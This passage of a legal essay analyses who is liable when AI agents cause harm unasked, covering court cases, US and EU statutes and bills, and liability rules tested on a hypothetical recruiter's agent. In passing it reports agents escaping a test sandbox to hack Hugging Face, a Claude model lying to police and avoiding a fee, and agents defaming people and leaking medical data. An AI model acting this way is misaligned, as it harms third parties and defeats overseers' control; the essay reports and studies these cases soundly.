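Perplexity succeeded with much the same argument that failed for Otter, that its product is just something the user operates. The outcomes differed partly because the statutes raised different questions. The Ninth Circuit had to decide who entered a computer, while Lee had to decide whether Otter might be listening for its own purposes. The cases were also at different stages, so Lee had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, whereas Amazon had to show that it was likely to win.

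The August ruling is narrow, even on hacking law. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a civil claim requires, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself have access. The court also did not rule on tort claims.

### Amazon's remaining claims, and its customers' exposure

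On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 September the court rejected its latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is now back before the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something inconsistent with what its servers had done. If Amazon could prove that those servers did contact its own, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. No decision on the new complaint has been reported.

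A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an early appeal over its scraping of public LinkedIn profiles, but a judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon may have more trouble showing that Perplexity agreed to its terms. It could instead argue that Perplexity knowingly induced customers to break their agreements with Amazon, a tort called interference with contract. Amazon's warning before Comet's release would help prove that Perplexity knew.

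Amazon's customers did accept its terms. When Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in September, it told shoppers in a popup that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if Perplexity is not liable. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon would struggle to show that one customer's purchase through an agent lost it much money, so closing the customer's account is a more realistic sanction than a lawsuit.

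All of this assumes that the user sent the agent to Amazon. Suppose the workshop owner tells a similar agent only to "find cheaper hinges", and it logs in to Amazon with a password saved in her browser. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she gained access, but the CFAA requires intention and she may never have thought of Amazon. If the developer did not gain access, the CFAA may apply to nobody. Amazon could still claim that she broke her contract, because breach of contract generally doesn't require intention.

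The developer would be at greater legal risk if the agent ran on the developer's servers and logged in from there, as many AI agents do. The developer could no longer say that only the customer's computer had contacted Amazon, and the case would look much more like *Power Ventures*, in which the users' consent was not enough. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections from their own servers.

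## Statutes and bills on harm that an agent causes unasked

Congress and California passed their hacking and wiretap laws long before anyone sold AI agents. A few newer laws and bills deal with AI directly. California and Utah bar companies from blaming their software, the European Union has extended its defective products law to software, and members of Congress have proposed new legal claims against developers. Delaware is considering a legal form for AI-run companies.

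| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone sued over AI that they developed, modified or used |
| Utah's rule on generative AI | In force since May 2024 | Businesses covered by the state's consumer-protection statutes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Mainly manufacturers and importers |
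| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in the Senate on 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers of AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | Developers |
| Delaware's AIC | Proposal of July 2026 | Companies run by AI |

How much each statute or bill helps depends on the kind of harm. The driver the workshop's mail agent called a thief has lost reputation and perhaps work. A customer the agent wrongly promised free delivery has lost money. Tom, whose doctor's note the office agent sent to a client, has lost privacy.

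### California's ban on blaming the software

AB 316 added a section to California's Civil Code that bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule covers developers, deployers and users, including hobbyists. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include both chatbots and agents.

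*Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) contained the ban when Assembly Member Krell introduced it in January 2025, but it did not mention other defences. Amendments on the Senate floor that September clarified which defences remain, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Under the final text, a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

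If the driver sued the workshop owner in California, she could not avoid liability by arguing that the software invented the theft by itself. She could still dispute causation by arguing that he lost his job for another reason. She could also argue that nobody would expect a program for answering mail to accuse someone of a crime. If she blamed the developer for selling a mail agent with no approval step, a jury might divide the fault between her and the developer. The jury could not assign a share to the agent, which is neither a person nor an entity.

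Her argument about foreseeability comes close to the one the law bans, because both rely on the fact that nobody told the agent to make the accusation. But a claimant can answer hers with evidence, such as earlier incidents. A judge would presumably have to admit the log as evidence that the agent acted unasked, and then tell the jury what it may not conclude from that. The deployer of MJ Rathbun would be in the same position if Californian law applied to the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

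Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law-firm commentary, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because AB 316 creates no new claim, and the claimant must still prove everything they had to prove before. If the agent had accused the mayor, he would still need to show actual malice, because that is part of his case and not a defence. Yao adds that the law does not settle how a user and a developer should share responsibility.

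AB 316 most clearly rules out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. That argument had already failed without a statute, so AB 316 may shorten lawsuits more than it changes who wins them. The customer who was promised free delivery gains about as much from the statute as the driver does. She can ignore any claim that the agent made the promise on its own, but she still has to prove carelessness or a contract.

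Tom would need a separate legal basis too. California's consumer privacy act lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proof of loss, when a larger business's poor security exposes certain kinds of unencrypted data, including medical information. Under AB 316, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent picked the attachment, but Tom would still have to show that the firm's security was unreasonable.

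The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a model bill for other states. It too provides that "acted on its own" is never a defence, but it goes further: it would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer of a product and void contracts in which such a developer shifts its liability to other businesses. The provision on contracts could matter a great deal to the workshop owner, who probably accepted the developer's standard terms without negotiating. The model bill has no legal force until a state enacts it.

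### Utah's rule for consumer law

Utah adopted a similar rule in its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection statutes cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act".

The Utah rule is narrower than California's AB 316 because it covers only generative AI and only the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Within that scope it is simpler to apply, because a company cannot excuse itself by blaming the AI, whether or not someone gave the AI an instruction. A California court has to decide whether a defense amounts to claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

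A customer in Utah who relied on the promise of free delivery could therefore complain to the Division, or sue for her loss or $2,000, whichever is greater. But Utah's main consumer statute defines many deceptive practices as acts a supplier commits "knowingly or intentionally". The workshop owner could say that she did not know about the promise. She would then be denying part of the offence, not blaming the AI. The rule does not state that software's output counts as its owner's knowledge, and no court is known to have decided the point.

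The Utah statute does not help the driver, because a letter accusing him of theft is not a consumer transaction with him. It does not help Tom either, unless he was a customer of a business that had promised to keep his information private.

### Software as a product in the European Union

Product liability lets victims claim without proving fault, which neither state law does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules will still cover most agents now in use.

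Article 4 defines software as a product, and the preamble confirms that this includes AI systems, even if the customer uses them over the internet. The manufacturer is liable if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. A deployer is not liable merely for using the product, but can become liable by modifying it substantially.

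The Directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore could not escape liability just because nobody told its agent to do what it did. The developer has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though countries may restrict this defence in some circumstances.

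The rules on evidence may help claimants most. Under article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or an agent's logs. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not comply with safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, it can be enough to show that a defect is likely. The court can presume the causal link in a similar way. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

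These rules would be well suited to a case in which a household robot injured an infant and nobody could work out why. The robot's maker could no longer win simply because the family's experts could not explain what had happened inside the software.

### Why reputation and privacy fall outside the Directive

These provisions help only human beings whose loss counts as "damage" under article 6. The article covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes.

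The list includes neither the driver's lost reputation nor the customer's delivery charge. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". Recital 20 distinguishes destroying data from leaking it and leaves compensation for leaks to the GDPR. If an agent had wiped Tom's family photographs from his own laptop, he could claim the cost of recovering them. But the agent sent his doctor's note to a client, and the Directive does not apply because the note still exists. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, could not claim either, because it is a company and used the data for professional purposes.

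The words "by themselves" still allow some claims. If the accusation made the driver clinically depressed, that would count as an injury, and he could claim the resulting financial losses, such as wages he missed while ill. He could perhaps also claim compensation for the suffering itself, if national law allows it. Ordinary distress, which is enough for damages under the GDPR, would not count.

The developer would then argue that a false letter is not a defective product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The EU Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A recital in the new Directive keeps this distinction by stating that information is not a product.

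The driver could reply that he is complaining about software that sends unchecked accusations, not only about the words. That distinction seems reasonable, since a newspaper does not compose its own columns, but the courts have not yet ruled on it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law for harms like these, the draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022. It covered fault-based claims for any type of damage that national law recognised, so it could have applied to lost reputation in a country where the driver can sue for that. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later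 that year.

The driver probably lost little from the withdrawal. A mail agent for a furniture workshop is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove, and it is fairly easy to show that an owner who required no approval let the letter go out. Even with the presumption, he would have had to prove that she was careless. The withdrawal matters more to someone harmed by a complex high-risk system who cannot find out how it worked.

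European victims of false statements and leaks therefore still depend on national law and the GDPR. The Munich publishers and the doctor in Aachen obtained their injunctions without any special law on AI liability.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill and hacking

The proposals in Congress followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites METR's finding that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board.

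A Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hawley wants developers to face product-liability standards, according to Krishnan (2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). On 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as a bill to ensure that "AI agent operators and developers are held liable for hacking incidents".

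Stanciuc reports that a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. Graham (2026) explains in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that this liability would be both criminal and civil. This would be a substantial change, because existing federal hacking law requires intent. A prosecutor or victim could instead examine what the company did beforehand.

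Graham describes the bill as introduced, while Hawley's release says only that the senators announced it. No vote has been reported.

Hacking is a small part of the problem. The bill would not help the driver or the customer. It probably would not help Tom either, since his manager's firm had given the agent access to the mailbox. It would be more likely to help the state agency whose fee a Claude model avoided, if getting around a payment page counts as hacking.

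Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a separate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on the day of OpenAI's disclosure. According to a summary of the draft by Warner's office (2026), AI agents would owe their users a legal duty of loyalty and would have to protect user data strictly. Tom was not the agent's user, and the summary mentions no protection for people whose data an agent finds in someone else's mailbox.

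### The CLAIM Act and liability without fault

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. In her news release, she presents the act as a way to hold developers accountable for harms their agents cause. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties (people who never used the product) to sue.

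According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This is the strict liability that the judge in *Walters* refused to create. The driver would no longer have to identify a precaution that the mail agent's developer should have taken, and he could sue a company that is probably much richer than the workshop.

How much the draft helps him depends on what counts as harm and on the First Amendment. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court let states choose their own standard for defamation of private individuals as long as they did not impose liability without fault. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a developer sued for a false statement on a matter of public concern would argue that a private claimant must still prove at least negligence and a public figure must prove actual malice. An accusation in a private e-mail about missing timber may not be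 a matter of public concern, and the Court has never clearly decided whether strict liability is allowed in such cases.

Tom would face a different constitutional limit. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties could sue over that error in federal court, because the others had suffered no concrete harm. Tom would probably qualify because his colleagues and the client received his note, but someone whose data an agent had only copied into its own memory might not.

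The customer's claim under the draft depends on whether it covers purely financial loss. American product liability law usually does not, and leaves such disputes to contract law. If the final text did the same, she would have to rely on the workshop's promise.

The CLAIM Act targets developers, but an older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, also covers deployers. The bill's text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has a separate section on each. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system without authorisation, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. That would protect a small business like the workshop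 from paying for a defect it did not create, though it would not obviously protect an owner who had given the agent too much access.

### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration wants neither kind of bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

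Several cases support the administration's position. Jake Moffatt recovered his money under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, and Derek Mobley is suing Workday for age discrimination under a statute from 1967. Judges can also adapt old rules to facts a legislature would not have predicted, whereas a statute written in 2023 might have covered only chatbots.

But existing law often does not produce the result Bessent describes. OpenAI was not liable for the story ChatGPT generated about Mark Walters. Possibly nobody committed an offence when a Claude model lied to the police. If the administration wants creators to be held responsible for everything their models generate, the CLAIM Act comes closer to that than the existing law the administration defends.

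Most of the existing liability law is also state law, which Congress could restrict. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could override AB 316 and the Utah rule. Claimants would lose a great deal if it also overrode the ordinary law of negligence and defamation, but little if that law survived, because courts were already unlikely to accept that software is to blame.

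### Delaware's company without human managers

All these texts assign liability to existing people and companies. In July 2026, officials in Delaware, where about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, proposed a new kind of legal entity that an AI agent could run, called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all under supervision in a regulatory trial, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026).

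Delaware law now requires every corporate director to be a human being. The AIC would change that, but the company would hold the rights and duties, so the software would not become a legal person. The European Parliament went further in 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause, but it decided in 2020 that AI did not need legal personality.

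The AIC was still a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn (2026) identified transparency as a major open question in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October for documents about the plan.

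An AIC would give victims a named defendant with an address in Delaware, which Shambaugh lacked. But the AIC might not have enough money to pay them, and a company's investors normally risk only what they put in. If an AIC with $5,000 in the bank defamed the driver and he won $200,000, he would collect 2.5% of the award.

Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, but reluctantly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued him personally, and the state's highest court held that a company's having too little money was not enough by itself to make its owner liable. Delaware's courts similarly look for fraud or injustice in the use of the company itself. Someone with twenty AI agents could divide them among twenty AICs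 in the same way, so that a claim against one AIC would not reach the money in the others.

The people behind an AIC would still be liable for their own wrongs unless the statute protected them. A founder who carelessly gave the agent access to private files could be sued personally for negligence. But a claimant would first have to learn who the founder was, which makes Quinn's concern about transparency important, and the founder could argue that the AIC had chosen its own permissions. The new form would therefore protect founders better than victims, but Delaware could prevent much of this by requiring each AIC to carry insurance and to name a person who is liable if the insurance runs out.

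Even with a company to sue, the mayor would still have to prove actual malice. In *Starbuck*, the judge looked for knowledge among the people responsible for the publication, and an AIC might have no such people. Unless the statute treated information in the agent's records as the company's knowledge, an AIC could libel officials with less legal risk than a newspaper.

The new form could also make some deployers more liable than they are now, because an AIC, unlike the workshop's software, could be a legal agent. If the owner hired an AIC to answer her mail and it called the driver a thief, the driver could rely on section 7.08 of the Restatement, which makes a principal liable for some false statements by an agent with apparent authority. He would still have to show that the AIC had committed defamation, but he could then collect from the workshop even if the AIC had no money.

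## Five ways to allocate liability, tested on one example

Delaware's proposal would give some victims another company to sue but would not settle which of the people behind an AI agent should pay. According to Stanciuc, American law is unclear on whether the developer or the deployer is to blame when an agent causes harm. Scholars have proposed several rules, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same facts.

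A small recruitment firm gives an AI agent its files, a web browser and a mail account, and tells it to "keep our contacts informed". The agent decides to write a newsletter. While looking for news, it finds a report that a woman called Helen Marsh has gone to prison for fraud, and mistakes her for another Helen Marsh, a director of a rival firm. It sends 400 clients and candidates an email saying that the director has a fraud conviction. It also attaches a doctor's note that the director sent years earlier to postpone an interview, when the recruitment firm was helping her find a job. Nobody reads the email before it goes out, and the director loses $100,000 in business.

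In this example, American law applies, one company developed both the model and the agent software, and Helen is a private figure, so she does not have to prove actual malice.

### Negligence and the cost of a review

Whether it was negligent to let software write to 400 people without anyone reading the messages first depends partly on how burdensome more care would have been. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

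Suppose the recruiter's agent sends 10,000 messages a year, counting a mass mailing as one, and an employee could review each for $2, or $20,000 a year in total. Assume, generously, that the employee would stop every harmful message, and that each would otherwise cause a loss of $100,000.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Expected number a year | Expected loss | Cost of review | Is it negligent to skip the review? |
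|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | No |

The cost of review equals the average cost of the harm when one message in 50,000 is harmful. If the agent is safer than that, Helen recovers nothing for the missing review, although she has lost just as much. She would recover only under strict liability, which would shift her loss to the recruiter. Even then, the recruiter would not start reviewing messages, and just as many harmful ones would go out, because paying an average of $10,000 for the harm is cheaper than paying $20,000 to prevent it.

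But Helen can propose a cheaper precaution. Suppose only 500 of the messages go to more than 50 people or carry an attachment, and all the harmful ones are among them. Reviewing those 500 would cost $1,000, so skipping that review is negligent even at odds of one in 100,000. Negligence is even easier to show for the medical note, because the agent did not need old candidate files to write a newsletter and somebody could have closed the folder in a few minutes. American courts disagree on when a firm owes people a duty of care over their data, though Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recognised one for an employer in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018).

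No court will have figures this precise. A new agent has no reliable error rate, and a jury would probably base its decision on a general impression of what a sensible recruiter does.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) makes the best case for negligence. Many of the benefits of a useful model go to people other than the company that releases it, so making the company pay for all the harm could discourage uses that are good on balance. A court deciding a negligence claim can consider both the benefits and the harm. Negligence also covers testing, monitoring and the decision to release a model, as well as the model's design.

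Helen would have difficulty proving her case, especially against the developer. She would have to identify something the developer should have done differently, which Mark Walters failed to do against OpenAI. Ramakrishnan adds that Helen may struggle to find an expert witness, because many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access.

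Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule. If a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, or that clearly falls short of the safety people expect, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took care. Courts already draw similar inferences about products that obviously fail. The rule would help Helen if a judge accepted that naming the wrong person as a criminal is a malfunction rather than an ordinary mistake.

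### Vicarious liability and the frolic

Under vicarious liability, Helen would not have to argue about the recruiter's precautions. Courts do not currently apply it to software, because a tool cannot commit a wrong. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) argues that they should, by comparing an AI system with an employee. The recruiter would then have to pay if a human assistant would have committed a tort by sending the same email, however carefully the recruiter had set up the agent. This is fair in one sense, because the recruiter put the agent to work and profits from what it does.

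A court would still have to decide whether the agent fell below the standard of a careful person. Ramakrishnan warns that much of what AI does has no sensible human comparison, but the false claim of a conviction does have one, since a careful assistant would check whether two people with the same name are the same person. Making the claim also falls well within the task, because an overeager employee might easily pass on bad news about a competitor.

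The medical note is further from the task. If an employee had attached it out of spite, he might have been on a frolic, like the auditor in *Morrisons*, in which case the recruiter would not be vicariously liable. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) applies this idea to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On that argument, an agent that defies its instructions and goes on a frolic is no longer anyone's agent.

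The frolic limit is hard to apply to software because the Restatement's test depends on whether the employee intended to serve the employer. If software has no intentions in law, it never intends to serve the recruiter, and a court reading the test literally would put every email outside the scope of employment. Alternatively, a court could reason that software has no purposes of its own to pursue, so it could never go on a frolic and the limit would disappear. Under either reading, the court would treat the accusation and the note the same way.

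Some scholars would let courts attribute intentions to software. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent pursuing goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making the system a legal person. A court could use these factors to decide what the agent was trying to do.

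But the frolic limit also has a basis that doesn't apply to software. A driver who takes the van to the coast for the weekend does so for his own benefit, and a cyclist he injures there can still sue him. The agent gains nothing from sending the note, and Helen cannot sue it. If the recruiter escapes liability and she cannot prove that the developer was at fault, nobody pays her. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) calls it a legal fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents without principals, which seems right here.

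The limit would also favour firms that use erratic software. Suppose a predictable agent and an erratic one each send ten harmful messages, and each message causes $100,000 in losses. Nine of the predictable agent's messages are mistakes in carrying out its task, and one is unrelated to the task. For the erratic agent, the numbers are two and eight. The victims lose $1 million in either case, but the firm pays $900,000 if it uses the predictable agent and only $200,000 if it uses the erratic one. Few firms would buy an erratic agent just to reduce their liability, since it would also annoy their customers, but they would have less reason to pay for a better one.

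An agent's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the deployer from negligence, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues add that there are public cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so deployers ought to know it can happen.

American courts have sometimes read the scope of employment more broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some valves and partly sank the dry dock it was in. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the appeals court held the government liable because such damage was a foreseeable risk of its activities. Applied to AI agents, this approach would remove the reward for unpredictability, but the frolic limit would then exclude very few acts.

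### Full responsibility for the deployer

A simpler rule would make the recruiter liable for everything its agent does in the course of its deployment, so Helen would only need to know who sent the email. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) says that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company is liable for inaccuracies in what its human writers produce, so it should also be liable for inaccuracies in what its software writes.

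Schneier's main argument is that if employers could avoid liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace people with it even where people did the job better. Suppose a human writer costs the recruiter $40,000 a year and causes $5,000 of harm, while the agent costs $2,000 and causes the $50,000 of harm in the table. If the recruiter has to pay for the harm, the writer costs $45,000 in total and the agent $52,000, so it keeps the writer. If it can blame the software for the agent's harm, it saves $43,000 by switching.

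Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from a similar principle, that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Because software lacks intentions, they would judge its use by objective standards such as reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only if they acted recklessly or knowingly. The law protects people from liability for honest mistakes so that they are not afraid to speak, and software doesn't need that protection because it feels no fear. However, the recruiter might be afraid, and could answer that the law still protects the people who use the software.

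For defamation, Ayres and Balkin would make designers responsible for careless design and training, and would expect people who publish AI text to take reasonable steps to verify it. If an AI agent requests the text from a model, they would treat the case much like a defective-product case. Under this approach, Helen could blame the recruiter for publishing without any check and the developer for a design that allowed it, but she would have to prove carelessness because liability would not be automatic.

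Treating an agent exactly like staff would not give full responsibility either, because employers can escape liability when an employee was on a "frolic", acting for personal ends instead of doing the job. A supporter of the rule has to drop that exception. The best reason to drop it is that the agent cannot put a private life or a grudge ahead of the recruiter's work. European data protection law already comes close to full responsibility for the medical note. Under *GP v. juris*, a controller cannot excuse itself merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions.

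The strongest objection is that the recruiter may be unable to prevent the harm. It can limit the agent's access and read its messages, but it cannot retrain a model that confuses people with the same name. If a thousand recruiters use the product and each pays for its own accidents, the developer has less reason to correct the fault. Customers might leave for a safer product, but they cannot easily tell which one is safer.

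The rule also depends on identifying the deployer. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that some AI agents have no identifiable human in a position of responsibility. The deployer of MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, is still anonymous. Anonymity would be an obstacle under every rule aimed at deployers, but full responsibility gives people who plan to use agents carelessly more reason to hide their identity.

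### Sorting by the interaction log

Yao would decide between deployer and developer by examining the interaction log, a timed record of the instructions, the agent's intermediate steps, the tools it used and any approvals. A court would ask four questions about the step that caused the harm:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
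3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

If there is a connecting chain, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses the method. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer who gave the agent that freedom. If there is no chain, the agent has substituted an objective of its own, which Yao calls a computational frolic. Yao would then release the person who assigned the task from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

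The recruiter assigned the task and configured the agent, so comparing the agent to a contractor does not automatically release the recruiter from liability. If the log shows that the agent searched for industry news, opened the fraud story, drafted a newsletter and sent it, those steps connect the accusation to the instruction. The agent had permission to send e-mail, but it sent a damaging claim to 400 outsiders without confirmation.

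If the product offered no way to require approval, much of the liability would move to the developer. The recruiter's share would grow if the recruiter had switched approval off after a specific warning. Yao would not let a general instruction to "send replies autonomously" excuse a design that allows an agent to invent accusations and publish them.

The medical note could produce a different result, even though it was in the same email. If the log shows that the agent attached it as background on Helen, the note is connected to the task. If the log contains no reason for attaching it, the note looks like a frolic, and the developer would be liable instead of the recruiter. The recruiter still benefits when its agent does something inexplicable, but under Yao's rule the loss falls on a company that can correct the software or charge more for it.

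This approach depends heavily on the quality of the log, because the reasons a model records may not match what produced the action. A developer could also train its agents to record a plausible link to the task before every step, which would let it avoid strict liability.

Moving liability to the developer could also leave Helen without compensation, since strict product liability does not usually cover harm to reputation. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

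Yao treats MJ Rathbun as a mixed case. The agent was following a human objective when the deployer told it to fix bugs and blog about its work. It moved towards a frolic when it responded to the rejection of its code with a personal attack. Publication is again a design question, because the agent took a legally important step without confirmation. The deployer's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warnings. The developer could be primarily liable if the system allowed such posts without review.

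The post was arguably more closely connected to the task than Yao's account implies, since the deployer had asked for blog posts about the agent's dealings on GitHub. The deployer had also told the agent to respond without consulting them, which looks like a deliberate choice to relax control. Shifting liability would also do little for Shambaugh in practice, since the deployer has not said whose model wrote the post.

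Yao's framework is more persuasive as design advice. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already ask for permission before technically risky steps, such as running commands. Yao would add confirmation before legally risky ones, such as publishing a factual claim about a third party. That might have stopped the email about Helen if someone at the recruiter had read it before approving it. Yao concedes that people may get used to approving everything.

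### Strict liability

Every rule based on fault leaves some victims unpaid. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Helen is in much the same position when one message in 100,000 is harmful, because reviewing every message would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks companies should pay even then. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that courts examine carelessness too narrowly. If the driver of a large car hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Under strict liability, the driver has to consider all of that because he pays for any harm he causes. Helen is like the pedestrian. She never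 bought the agent, so she could not demand a safer one or take her business elsewhere.

Safety improves more if the developer pays. Suppose a thousand recruiters each send 10,000 messages a year and one message in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful messages and $10 million in losses. A technical fix that cost $3 million a year and halved the error rate would prevent $5 million in losses a year, but no single recruiter could justify paying for it. A developer might be negligent if it already knew about the fix and did not use it. Having to pay the $10 million would also give it a reason to look for such fixes.

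Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would impose a narrower form of strict liability. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Weil's example is an agent that steals identities and hides the evidence after someone tells it to start a profitable internet business. For torts that require a state of mind, courts would presume that the AI system had the state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a human, unless the developer rebutted that presumption.

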